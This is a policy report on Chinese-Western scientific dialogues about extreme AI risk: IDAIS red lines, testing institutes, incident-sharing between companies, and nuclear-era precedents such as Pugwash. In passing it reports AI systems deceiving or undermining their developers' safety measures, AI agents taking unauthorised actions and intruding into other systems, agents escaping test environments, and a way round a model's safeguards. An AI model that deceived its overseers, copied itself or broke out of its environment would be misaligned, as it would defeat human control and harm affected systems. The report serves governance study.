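### Five statements

| Meeting | Main worry | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control in the coming decades | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, rapid shutdown of dangerous systems |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophe within our lifetimes | Five red lines, enforced partly through access to world markets |
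| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe that could come at any time | An international body for emergency preparedness, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by existing systems | Testing and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by nonstate actors, some within a year | Testing and delayed release of dangerous models, controls on access, screening of DNA orders |

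The scientists released the first statement just before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints it in full. The signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line, but they did not specify the red lines.

The Beijing meeting supplied them. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

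- be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

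These lines are clearer than most diplomatic language, but they would be hard to enforce as written. A regulator could argue that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had crossed the fourth line. OpenAI could answer that the agents had not shown they could cause serious losses, since the statement gives no figure for "serious". The statement also does not define how often a system must mislead people to count as doing so "consistently".

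To make the red lines usable, the Venice group proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system's design makes harm improbable. A government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The group also recommended research on ways for states to check one another's claims, for instance with mechanisms built into AI chips. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, reprinted the recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

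In Shanghai, the signatories declared that some AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had mostly placed such dangers in the future, and that much of the rest of the text repeated them. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.

The London statement is narrower and much more detailed. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in both languages. The statement predicts that within a year, nonstate actors with minimal capacity will gain some state-level abilities to attack computer networks. It calls on governments and developers to set thresholds for such abilities. Models above those thresholds would have to be tested, and their release might be delayed, under law rather than voluntary promises.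 This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers can't recall them. For these models, the statement suggests removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, but it acknowledges that this would only slow the spread of that knowledge.

The demands also became easier for governments to accept. In Beijing, the scientists wanted to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules, which neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed likely to allow. The London text mostly calls on leading AI countries to build their own testing capacity and cooperate on a few matters, such as sharing signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks. It also states that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

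An early demand for safety spending also disappeared. The first two statements called on AI developers and government funders to devote at least a third of their AI research spending to safety. The Venice statement made this a long-term target for a set of international funds, and the London statement gives no figure.

### Who signed

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of its first four statements. Only four of the 19 people who signed the first statement worked at Chinese institutions, compared with about half of the signatories for both the Beijing and Shanghai statements.

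Chinese AI companies joined earlier than Western ones. The heads of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and RealAI signed in Beijing, along with the head of research at ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and again in Shanghai, where a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun and an adviser to the American company xAI also signed. None of the four lists includes an employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta.

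The Shanghai signatories also included two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. CAICT runs voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, so these two were better placed than most professors to use the statement.

### Singapore and the International AI Safety Report

Other scientific exchanges reach more people, but their participants ask less of governments. The first *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists research priorities for assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones and controlling them once they are in use. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, one of its planners, told Euronews (2025) that rivals have reason to cooperate because no government wants a nuclear accident, even in a rival country.

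The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the second edition, followed the exchange that Singapore hosted in May 2026. More AI companies contributed to it than to any IDAIS statement. Its organisers want governments and companies to invest more in safety research. It reports that revenues from the most advanced models had grown by more than 400% in a year. Companies can support a list of research topics more easily than a red line because the list does not require them to delay a product.

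The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, assesses the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it can cause harm. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists RAND and the Royal Society among its reviewers. The UK government, which hosted the project's secretariat, named Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the contributors to the 2024 interim edition.

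The report contains no specific policy recommendations. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that the slow progress in managing AI risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". IDAIS participants are freer to recommend policies because they don't need any government's approval.

### What scientists can settle

Scientists can work out what a test shows before officials argue about what to do. The London statement, for example, distinguishes between planning virology experiments and carrying them out. AI systems substantially improve people's written plans compared with internet access alone, but as of mid-2025 they could help non-experts with only some steps of the laboratory work. An official who heard only that AI helps people make viruses might exaggerate the danger or dismiss it. Governments can also use the distinction to decide what to test next.

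Published test results can reach scientists in a rival state without a meeting. On 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. Nine days later, Dong Ting of Tsinghua's CISS cited the results in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). This channel would probably remain open even if a dispute ended every dialogue, but readers abroad may need to question the testers to understand what they found.

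Scientists can also define a dangerous ability precisely enough for two governments to use the definition. For the incident channel, they could propose a test for whether a system can copy itself, specifying what counts as a copy, how much human help is allowed and how many test runs must succeed. Neither government would have to admit that one of its country's systems had failed. Officials in the same discussion would probably worry about which companies the definition might embarrass.

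But how much risk to accept is a political choice. Even if researchers from both countries agreed that a model had a one in a hundred chance of helping an amateur complete a dangerous experiment, they would have no authority to delay its release. The two governments might also disagree about whether the model's benefits justified that risk. Scientists outside a company may not even know that the model exists. Their tests also cannot show whether a government ordered an attack.

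### Common ground in official documents

Scientists can help the two governments act on concerns they already share without having to persuade them first. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for such concerns by comparing more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. The comparison uses categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. It found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems and the need to consult many groups.

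These subjects are much milder than self-copying or deceptive AI, so the study is better evidence for talks about testing and reliability than for agreement on the IDAIS red lines. The same words can also mean different things in different documents, as with Chinese and American definitions of an autonomous weapon. And a government may list a risk in a policy paper without wanting to discuss it with a rival.

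MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) concentrates on extreme risks and collects statements by Chinese leaders, including a speech by Xi in July 2026. MIRI, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, selected passages that it found encouraging. Such a selection can show that Chinese leaders talk about controlling AI, but it can't show how much weight they give this compared with economic growth.

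### Where the wording reappears

After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, quotes him but doesn't name a policy. Zhang may well be right, since he knows many people in Chinese government and industry, but he is also a founder of the dialogues.

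The closest match is a technical framework for managing severe AI risks, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It covers several of the dangers on the Beijing list, including cyberattacks, deception and self-copying, and combines red lines with early-warning indicators. An accompanying report tested 18 advanced models against them. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement.

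But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024, before the Venice meeting and before any of his staff had signed an IDAIS statement. He might have taken the idea of red lines from the Beijing meeting that March, but he could equally have taken it from Western AI companies, whose safety policies, as the Venice signatories acknowledged, used similar thresholds.

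The evidence from government policy is weaker. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 supports safety tests that several countries would recognise, which resembles a Venice recommendation. Concordia points out that the World AI Conference issued the plan, not the central government, and that nobody has named an organisation to carry it out. An update to CAICT's voluntary commitments at the same conference added a promise to take part in international safety dialogues but removed references to particular technologies, such as AI agents. The update came in the same week that two CAICT staff signed the Shanghai statement.

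A year later, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called for AI to remain under human control and warned, as the London statement does, that advanced AI could threaten critical infrastructure. The London meeting's main subject was keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, and in May 2026 Bessent had also described a US-Chinese protocol for doing so. The simplest explanation for this overlap is that everyone was reacting to the same new models. Tsinghua's two accounts of the London statement appeared on 27 May and 3 June, after the Beijing summit, and there is no public evidence that either delegation used the text.

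Scientists may have influenced institutions more than wording. In February 2025 several leading Chinese organisations introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and as evidence that safety ideas can spread between political systems without a treaty. Carnegie suggested that the Shanghai conference that July would be an early test of the association's influence within China.

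The association did fairly well. It organised the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where an official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed that it had government support. But the session's most concrete result was the updated set of voluntary commitments, which does not define the most serious risks.

### Complaints about the dialogues

Critics often complain that the same people attend every meeting, and the signatures largely support this. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one of the earlier statements. Six of the eight planners of the first Singapore Consensus had signed an IDAIS statement by then. Yao, Russell, Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang and Geoffrey Hinton, another frequent IDAIS participant, co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks in the journal *Science* (University of Oxford, 2024). Agreement between these documents is weak confirmation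 of their claims, because many of the same people wrote or signed them.

Repeated meetings have advantages, though. People who have known each other for three years can ask blunter questions, and some keep in touch between the large meetings. Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London dialogue, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). New people do join. Eleven of the Shanghai signatories had not signed before, and one of them, Pan Xudong of Fudan University, later contributed to the second Singapore Consensus.

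AI developers are also poorly represented in the dialogues, especially the American companies that would have to delay their most powerful models. Gardels sees the dialogues' distance from business as a strength, arguing that companies have strong incentives to move fast and that only disinterested experts can correct for this. This argument is persuasive when the subject is risks, but less so when it is remedies such as delayed release, which developers would have to carry out. Some signatories founded AI companies or work for them, so the group is not entirely disinterested.

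The organisers, the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, exist to reduce risks from advanced AI, and four of the forum's staff are among the Venice signatories. People who doubt that AI could escape human control are unlikely to attend or sign, so a consensus among those who do is weak evidence of what scientists in general believe. A government can still learn from it that prominent people in the rival country share a particular fear and will say so publicly. When Chinese participants with close ties to the state sign, this may also suggest that their government tolerates the view, though not that it agrees.

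Dong (2025), writing from the Chinese side in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, complains that experts identify shared risks at "conference after conference" and that their apparent consensus hides a deep paradox. The IDAIS record gives some support to this impatience, since the scientists asked for an international body in 2024 and two years later nobody had created one with the powers they described. Bengio replies that coordination can be informal and that agreements become more likely as evidence of danger accumulates. The Chinese association's early work is consistent with that, but his argument would be more convincing if he said how long governments should need.

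Some of these demands now have support well beyond the IDAIS group. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) does not say whether any of them work in China. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. A dialogue that included sceptics like him would probably produce a shorter statement, but officials in both capitals would find it harder to dismiss.

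## Contact between AI companies, laboratories and testing institutes

The people who run a dangerous technology can do things that outside scientists cannot, such as locking up the material or shutting down the machine. In the 1990s, staff of American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories did some of this work together through a "lab-to-lab" programme. A similar American programme with China ended in 1999 amid accusations of spying. There is much less public record of contact between American and Chinese AI companies.

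### Nuclear security in Russia

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of the sites that held its bomb-grade uranium and plutonium had poor security. The American and Russian governments tried to negotiate improvements, but each exchange of messages took months because committees in Washington had to approve what American diplomats said. After nearly two years, they agreed to protect a single production line at the Elektrostal plant. According to Talmadge's *Striking a Balance*, the uranium there posed almost no risk of ending up in a bomb.

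The American and Russian scientists moved faster. They had worked together on arms control experiments since 1986 and visited each other's secret laboratories in 1992. In April 1994, Charles Curtis, a new under secretary at the US Department of Energy, told Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, to go ahead with joint security work. The Russian scientists got Moscow's approval after a weekend of telephone calls. Within six weeks Hecker was signing contracts at Arzamas-16, a Russian weapons design centre.

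By the end of the year, the scientists had largely completed a security system for Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. For several years, only a run-down fence and an unarmed night watchman had protected the highly enriched uranium there. The early work cost less than $2 million. By the end of 1996, the programme was active at nine sites.

Talmadge attributes this speed largely to the order of decisions. The scientists settled the technical details first, then each group persuaded its own government. Officials found it hard to reject a detailed plan that their own experts had already accepted. An umbrella contract from January 1994 also meant the laboratories didn't have to renegotiate the same terms for every project.

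The scientists could also work around secrecy. Russian law barred Americans from the most sensitive buildings, so the Russians agreed to provide written certificates, technical reports, photographs and videotape showing that the equipment was in use.

Some of the scientists' earliest work was at Russia's most sensitive sites, which suggests they had not simply done the easy jobs first. But the programme benefited from conditions that would be hard to reproduce. The Russian state was weak, the minister in charge was himself a nuclear scientist, and the United States was paying. As the programme grew, officials in both capitals took tighter control and progress slowed.

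The wider programme lasted two decades and cost the Department of Energy about $4 billion. It strengthened security at hundreds of locations, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. Russia said in 2013 that the work at its own facilities was essentially complete, and formally ended the programme in December 2014.

### How the Chinese programme ended

Hecker hoped to build something similar with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls advice from Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist who had arranged many of the early contacts. Yang told him that he could deal directly with the academy if he came as a scientist but would have to go through a military commission in Beijing if he came as an official, with "no mixing" of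 the two.

Washington approved the programme of exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists in July 1994. Officials from six government bodies oversaw the exchanges, partly because they feared Chinese espionage, and limited the work mainly to nuclear security and arms control. Hecker complains that the Americans lost their close ties with the Chinese scientists as a result.

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) reports that the United States sent China no money and that each side contributed its own equipment and expertise. The main project was a demonstration near Beijing, in the summer of 1998, of ways to guard and track nuclear material. China's test-site institute refused to compare earthquake-monitoring data from mines because the data might have revealed the power of its past nuclear tests. Its caution was reasonable, since earlier American visitors had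 learned enough about the test tunnels to help the United States estimate the power of those tests more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

The programme ended because of a scandal that began outside it. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had secret details of the W88, an advanced American warhead. A US House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox later investigated, and its 1999 report, the Cox Report, alleged that visits to the laboratories helped China target American weapons scientists. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replied that everyone involved had recognised this risk from the start, and that the committee had ignored the controls at his own laboratory, Livermore.

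In March 1999, the US government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology.

A separate panel, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage. But it saw potential value in scientific contacts and recommended a proper assessment of them. Hecker maintains that nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory until 1997, so his own reputation is involved.

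Congress and government agencies discouraged further contact, and Beijing cut off the American weapons laboratories. But the Chinese academy kept meeting American academics, and the two countries' nuclear regulators kept working together on civilian power plants.

One of the surviving channels, a Stanford professor's contacts, helped Hecker meet Hu Side in January 2004. Hu, a former head of the academy, wanted to restart the programme. But the Chinese general in charge insisted on an American letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". According to Hecker, the general wanted a written vindication because the Cox Report had led many Chinese people to believe that their country's weapons scientists had succeeded by stealing.

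Some nuclear security work resumed through a civilian institute, but the weapons laboratories mostly stayed out of it. Ten years later, the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing for new exchanges, starting with less sensitive subjects, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

### Talks between AI companies

American and Chinese AI companies have occasionally made the same promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed safety commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each company promised to decide what level of risk from its own models would be intolerable, but the commitments did not create an emergency line between the companies. The first six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, were all American.

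Chinese technology companies and think tanks held informal talks with American counterparts before the September 2026 summit, according to a report by Eleanor Olcott and colleagues in the newspaper *Al Bayan*. Participants said both sides worried about very powerful systems escaping control.

The following month, a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). Concordia can explain Chinese safety work to OpenAI and perhaps make introductions, but it doesn't develop leading models and can't shut down a Chinese company's model in an emergency.

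American and Chinese engineers would have plenty to discuss. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's. A Chinese government-backed framework recommends that developers check safety during training and warns of models that deceive their testers or break out of test environments. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* notes that the framework is only guidance.

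### Separate networks of testers

Governments have also set up institutes to test advanced AI, and several belong to an international network. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists nine participants at the network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, including the United States, Britain, Singapore and the European Commission, but not China.

The network had just published the results of its third joint testing exercise, which examined AI agents. Singapore led tests of fraud and of whether agents leaked sensitive information, while Britain led tests of cybersecurity. By running tests together, institutes can find out whether their results differ because the models behave differently or because the institutes measure behavior differently. An American and a Chinese institute would need to know this before either could rely on the other's results.

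China's closest equivalent to these institutes is its AI Safety and Development Association. China has also begun to build its own international arrangements. In July 2026 CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and methods for evaluating models. That month 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes both initiatives.

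The two groups of testers could end up defining dangerous abilities differently. Singapore might help prevent this, since it belongs to the network and also hosts scientific exchanges that include CAICT staff.

Chinese testers may be wary of sharing findings with the United States. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with five leading companies. But an executive order in June 2026 set up a separate scheme for early access to new models. The order gave leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency, and only a consultative role to the institute's parent agency. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear how the scheme will relate to the institute's own tests. So a Chinese laboratory could reasonably ask whether anything it told the institute would reach an intelligence agency.

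### Export controls, copying and competition

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable the models for every customer to comply. Anthropic said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow way to get around Fable's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

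The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the letter in which the department said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for "deemed export". American law uses this term for releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then restored access worldwide.

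The order lasted 18 days and did not single out China. It restricted access to the models, and Anthropic's statement mentioned no ban on discussing them. But a company that has received such an order without warning will probably consult its lawyers before letting its engineers talk to a Chinese competitor. If one of Anthropic's AI agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers during those 18 days, a Chinese engineer at Anthropic could have spoken to the hospital's staff but could not have run the model to find out what went wrong.

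American companies also suspect Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to do this, according to The Straits Times. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

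The dispute also affected the informal talks. Four days after the accusation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American laboratories to slow down. He also wanted the United States to preserve its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and acting against distillation. Xiao Qian, whose institute at Tsinghua University had taken part in the talks, said that Chinese safety experts were disappointed and now saw less room for cooperation.

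The Cox Report had likewise made contact between laboratories look like an opportunity for theft. The problem may be worse for AI companies, because the accused firms are the ones American engineers would need to call. AI companies also compete commercially, which the nuclear laboratories did not.

Rival companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law, even if they do so for safety. Warning each other about incidents carries less legal risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies that properly shared information about cyber threats were unlikely to face antitrust problems.

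### What companies could share in an incident

Computer security specialists already exchange warnings across borders. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first computer emergency response team in 1988, after a self-spreading program disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. Such teams receive reports of attacks, alert those at risk and help them recover. Specialists also practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing the flaw.

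AI companies could combine these practices. Suppose that an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters the computers of a Chinese cloud provider. The two companies might proceed as follows:

1. The Chinese provider notices the intrusion and sends the American company the times, network addresses and accounts involved.
2. The American company confirms receipt, checks its own records and says whether the agent is its own.
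3. If it is, the company stops the agent and cancels any passwords or keys it was using. It tells the provider which machines the agent reached and what traces to look for.
4. Each company informs its own government, which can use the official incident channel if necessary.
5. If the agent exploited an unknown software flaw, the company that found the flaw tells the software's maker and keeps it secret until a repair is ready.
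6. Both companies publish an account of the incident.

None of these messages has to reveal how the model works or how to bring out its most dangerous abilities.

The American company could explain what its agent had done, but it could not prove that its government had not ordered the attack. It might also play down the damage to avoid lawsuits. An emergency response team in a third country could confirm who had sent a message and relay it if the companies could not talk directly.

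A software warning in 2021 shows that such contact can work and that a government can punish it. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free software component used worldwide. The company reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, and Apache fixed it. China's industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

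Chinese rules that took effect that September also forbid disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In the fifth step, a Chinese company could therefore tell the software's maker about the flaw but might not be allowed to tell the American AI company whose agent had exploited it.

American rules can interfere with contact too. In 2019 the main international association of emergency response teams suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of US export controls. Companies would need both governments to say in advance which facts the companies may share during an incident, much as Hecker's umbrella contract settled the general terms before the urgent work began.

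### Publishing test results

A company can also inform foreign readers by publishing its test results, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. It needs no permission from the readers' government, and US export controls generally do not cover published information.

Chinese developers use this channel unevenly. Only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year, according to Concordia figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. American engineers can therefore learn a good deal about Chinese safety research but little about how some of the most important Chinese models performed in tests.

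Companies also choose which results to release, and publication is usually too slow to serve as a warning. But if an American company had already reported that its agents sometimes escaped from tests, a Chinese cloud provider would have more reason to accept that an intrusion by one of them was an accident.

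## Nuclear and cyber dialogues as precedents

American scientists have discussed nuclear weapons with Soviet and Russian colleagues since 1957 and with Chinese colleagues since 1988. In that time, governments have broken off official talks on nuclear weapons and on hacking more than once. These older dialogues can show how well contact lasts over decades, because the AI dialogues are too recent to do so.

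### Pugwash, Dartmouth and the test ban

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs take their name from the village in Nova Scotia where about twenty scientists first met in July 1957. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. In a case study of the conferences on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rani finds that American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance at the time to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

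The clearest evidence that Pugwash reached governments dates from 1962. Washington, London and Moscow were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake, and Moscow was reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Scientists at that year's Pugwash conference suggested sealed "black boxes" of instruments that would record tremors automatically. British Pugwash (2025) attributes the idea to American and Soviet scientists, but President John F. Kennedy gave particular credit to two British scientists.

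The suggestion reached both leaders within weeks. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, raised it in a letter dated 28 September. *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, a White House tape transcript in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, records an adviser asking whether Khrushchev had offered such stations before and Kennedy bringing up Pugwash. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy then agreed that the conference had produced "some interesting suggestions", but he wanted more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned. He also insisted on some inspections because instruments could not always show what had caused a tremor.

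Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed the proposal by name in private letters, which is rare for a proposal from an unofficial dialogue, but it did not settle their dispute. Kennedy's published papers show that in January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations as Kennedy wished, but still disagreed about inspections. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* contains a later message in which Kennedy and the British prime minister called the remaining difference over the stations fairly narrow. Moscow was offering three inspections a year, and the Western countries wanted seven, down from about twenty.

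The governments never closed that gap. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Pugwash's best-documented proposal, the black boxes, was meant for underground tests, the part of the ban that the governments gave up.

Pugwash may still have helped in other ways. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) summarises a literature survey in which people closely involved in the negotiations credit the conferences directly. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the main scholarly case for their influence in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, and a reviewer in *Physics Today* found his argument powerful. But the governments had many other reasons to sign. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American negotiators were also thinking about world opinion, pressure from allies, the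 Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Dartmouth Conference, a second series of unofficial Soviet-American meetings, began at Dartmouth College in 1960 and relied more on writers, business leaders and former officials. Its American founder, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev while the test ban talks were stalled over inspections. He did so as a personal messenger, so his part in the test ban is little evidence of the influence of the conference's own proposals. Dartmouth's influence on the later missile defence treaty is even harder to trace.

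James Voorhees, who wrote a history of the Dartmouth Conference, distinguishes influencing policy directly from influencing the climate of opinion in which officials make it. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) apply this distinction to Pugwash in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. They conclude that the conferences arguably changed the climate of opinion and may also have changed policy. That conclusion seems about right for the test ban.

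### Persuading Soviet scientists about missile defence

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists came to believe that these defences would make both countries less safe. If one country protected its whole territory, the other could respond most cheaply by building enough warheads to overwhelm the defence. And if both had defences, the country that struck first would face only a weakened reply, which its defences might stop. Each would therefore have a reason to attack first in a crisis.

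Soviet participants did not accept this at first. Rani, who relies largely on Evangelista's research, reports that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two American scientists who met him before and after this change attributed it to informal meetings in between.

One of those meetings may have been the first session of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, a smaller bilateral series that grew out of Pugwash. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control*, the session took place off the record in June 1964. The series continued until 1975. The large conferences brought the scientists together, but apparently only several smaller meetings changed anyone's mind.

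Soviet leaders could easily have heard about the argument. Some of the scientists knew members of the leadership or worked for people who did. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting missile defences while a Soviet military official opposed it, and the disagreement attracted attention in Moscow. Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of the bilateral study group that December. But because Soviet policymaking was so secret, there is very little record of what advice the leaders received.

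The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, and the two governments reduced this to one in 1974. Pugwash (2025) gives a simple account in its slides, in which American scientists convinced Soviet scientists, who convinced their leaders. Rani is confident about the first step but much less so about the second. Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials, and they badly wanted an arms control agreement. They may also have concluded that the defences would not work, in which case they gave up almost nothing by limiting them.

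Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' concerns were crucial and that the leaders would have agreed anyway. She still calls the treaty an example of a big win for Track 2, and a reader of her study objected that the two judgements are hard to reconcile. The objection is fair, but a funder might accept those odds, since the American Pugwash group spent only about $20,500 in 1964.

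The United States had domestic reasons to sign. According to the same Pugwash slides, the US Army planned to place nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Residents objected, Congress began listening to scientists who criticised the system, and President Richard Nixon traded it for limits on the Soviet one. American scientists could make their case in public, while their Soviet colleagues had to persuade a few powerful men in private.

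People with a stake in Pugwash have claimed much more for it. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, credited its proposals with six agreements, including the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, according to slides from ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) explains that he was writing to justify continued support from his government.

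Pugwash was separate from the official channel, but the US and Soviet governments could both interfere with it. In the early 1960s the US State Department forbade members of one official advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The Soviet government tried to direct its delegation, with mixed success.

### One academy, two answers to Sakharov's exile

In January 1980 the Soviet government sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a critic of its human rights record, into internal exile in the closed city of Gorky. Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, called the exile "an act of deliberate bad will", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow*. The Academy had run exchanges with its Soviet counterpart for 21 years, and Sakharov was one of its foreign associates.

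Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reported that the Academy's council voted 10 to 3 in February to suspend all joint seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months. The suspension first affected a laser conference planned for that March in Arizona, with 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists. The council left decisions about individual visits to the consciences of those involved. It renewed the suspension in July and kept it in force until 1985.

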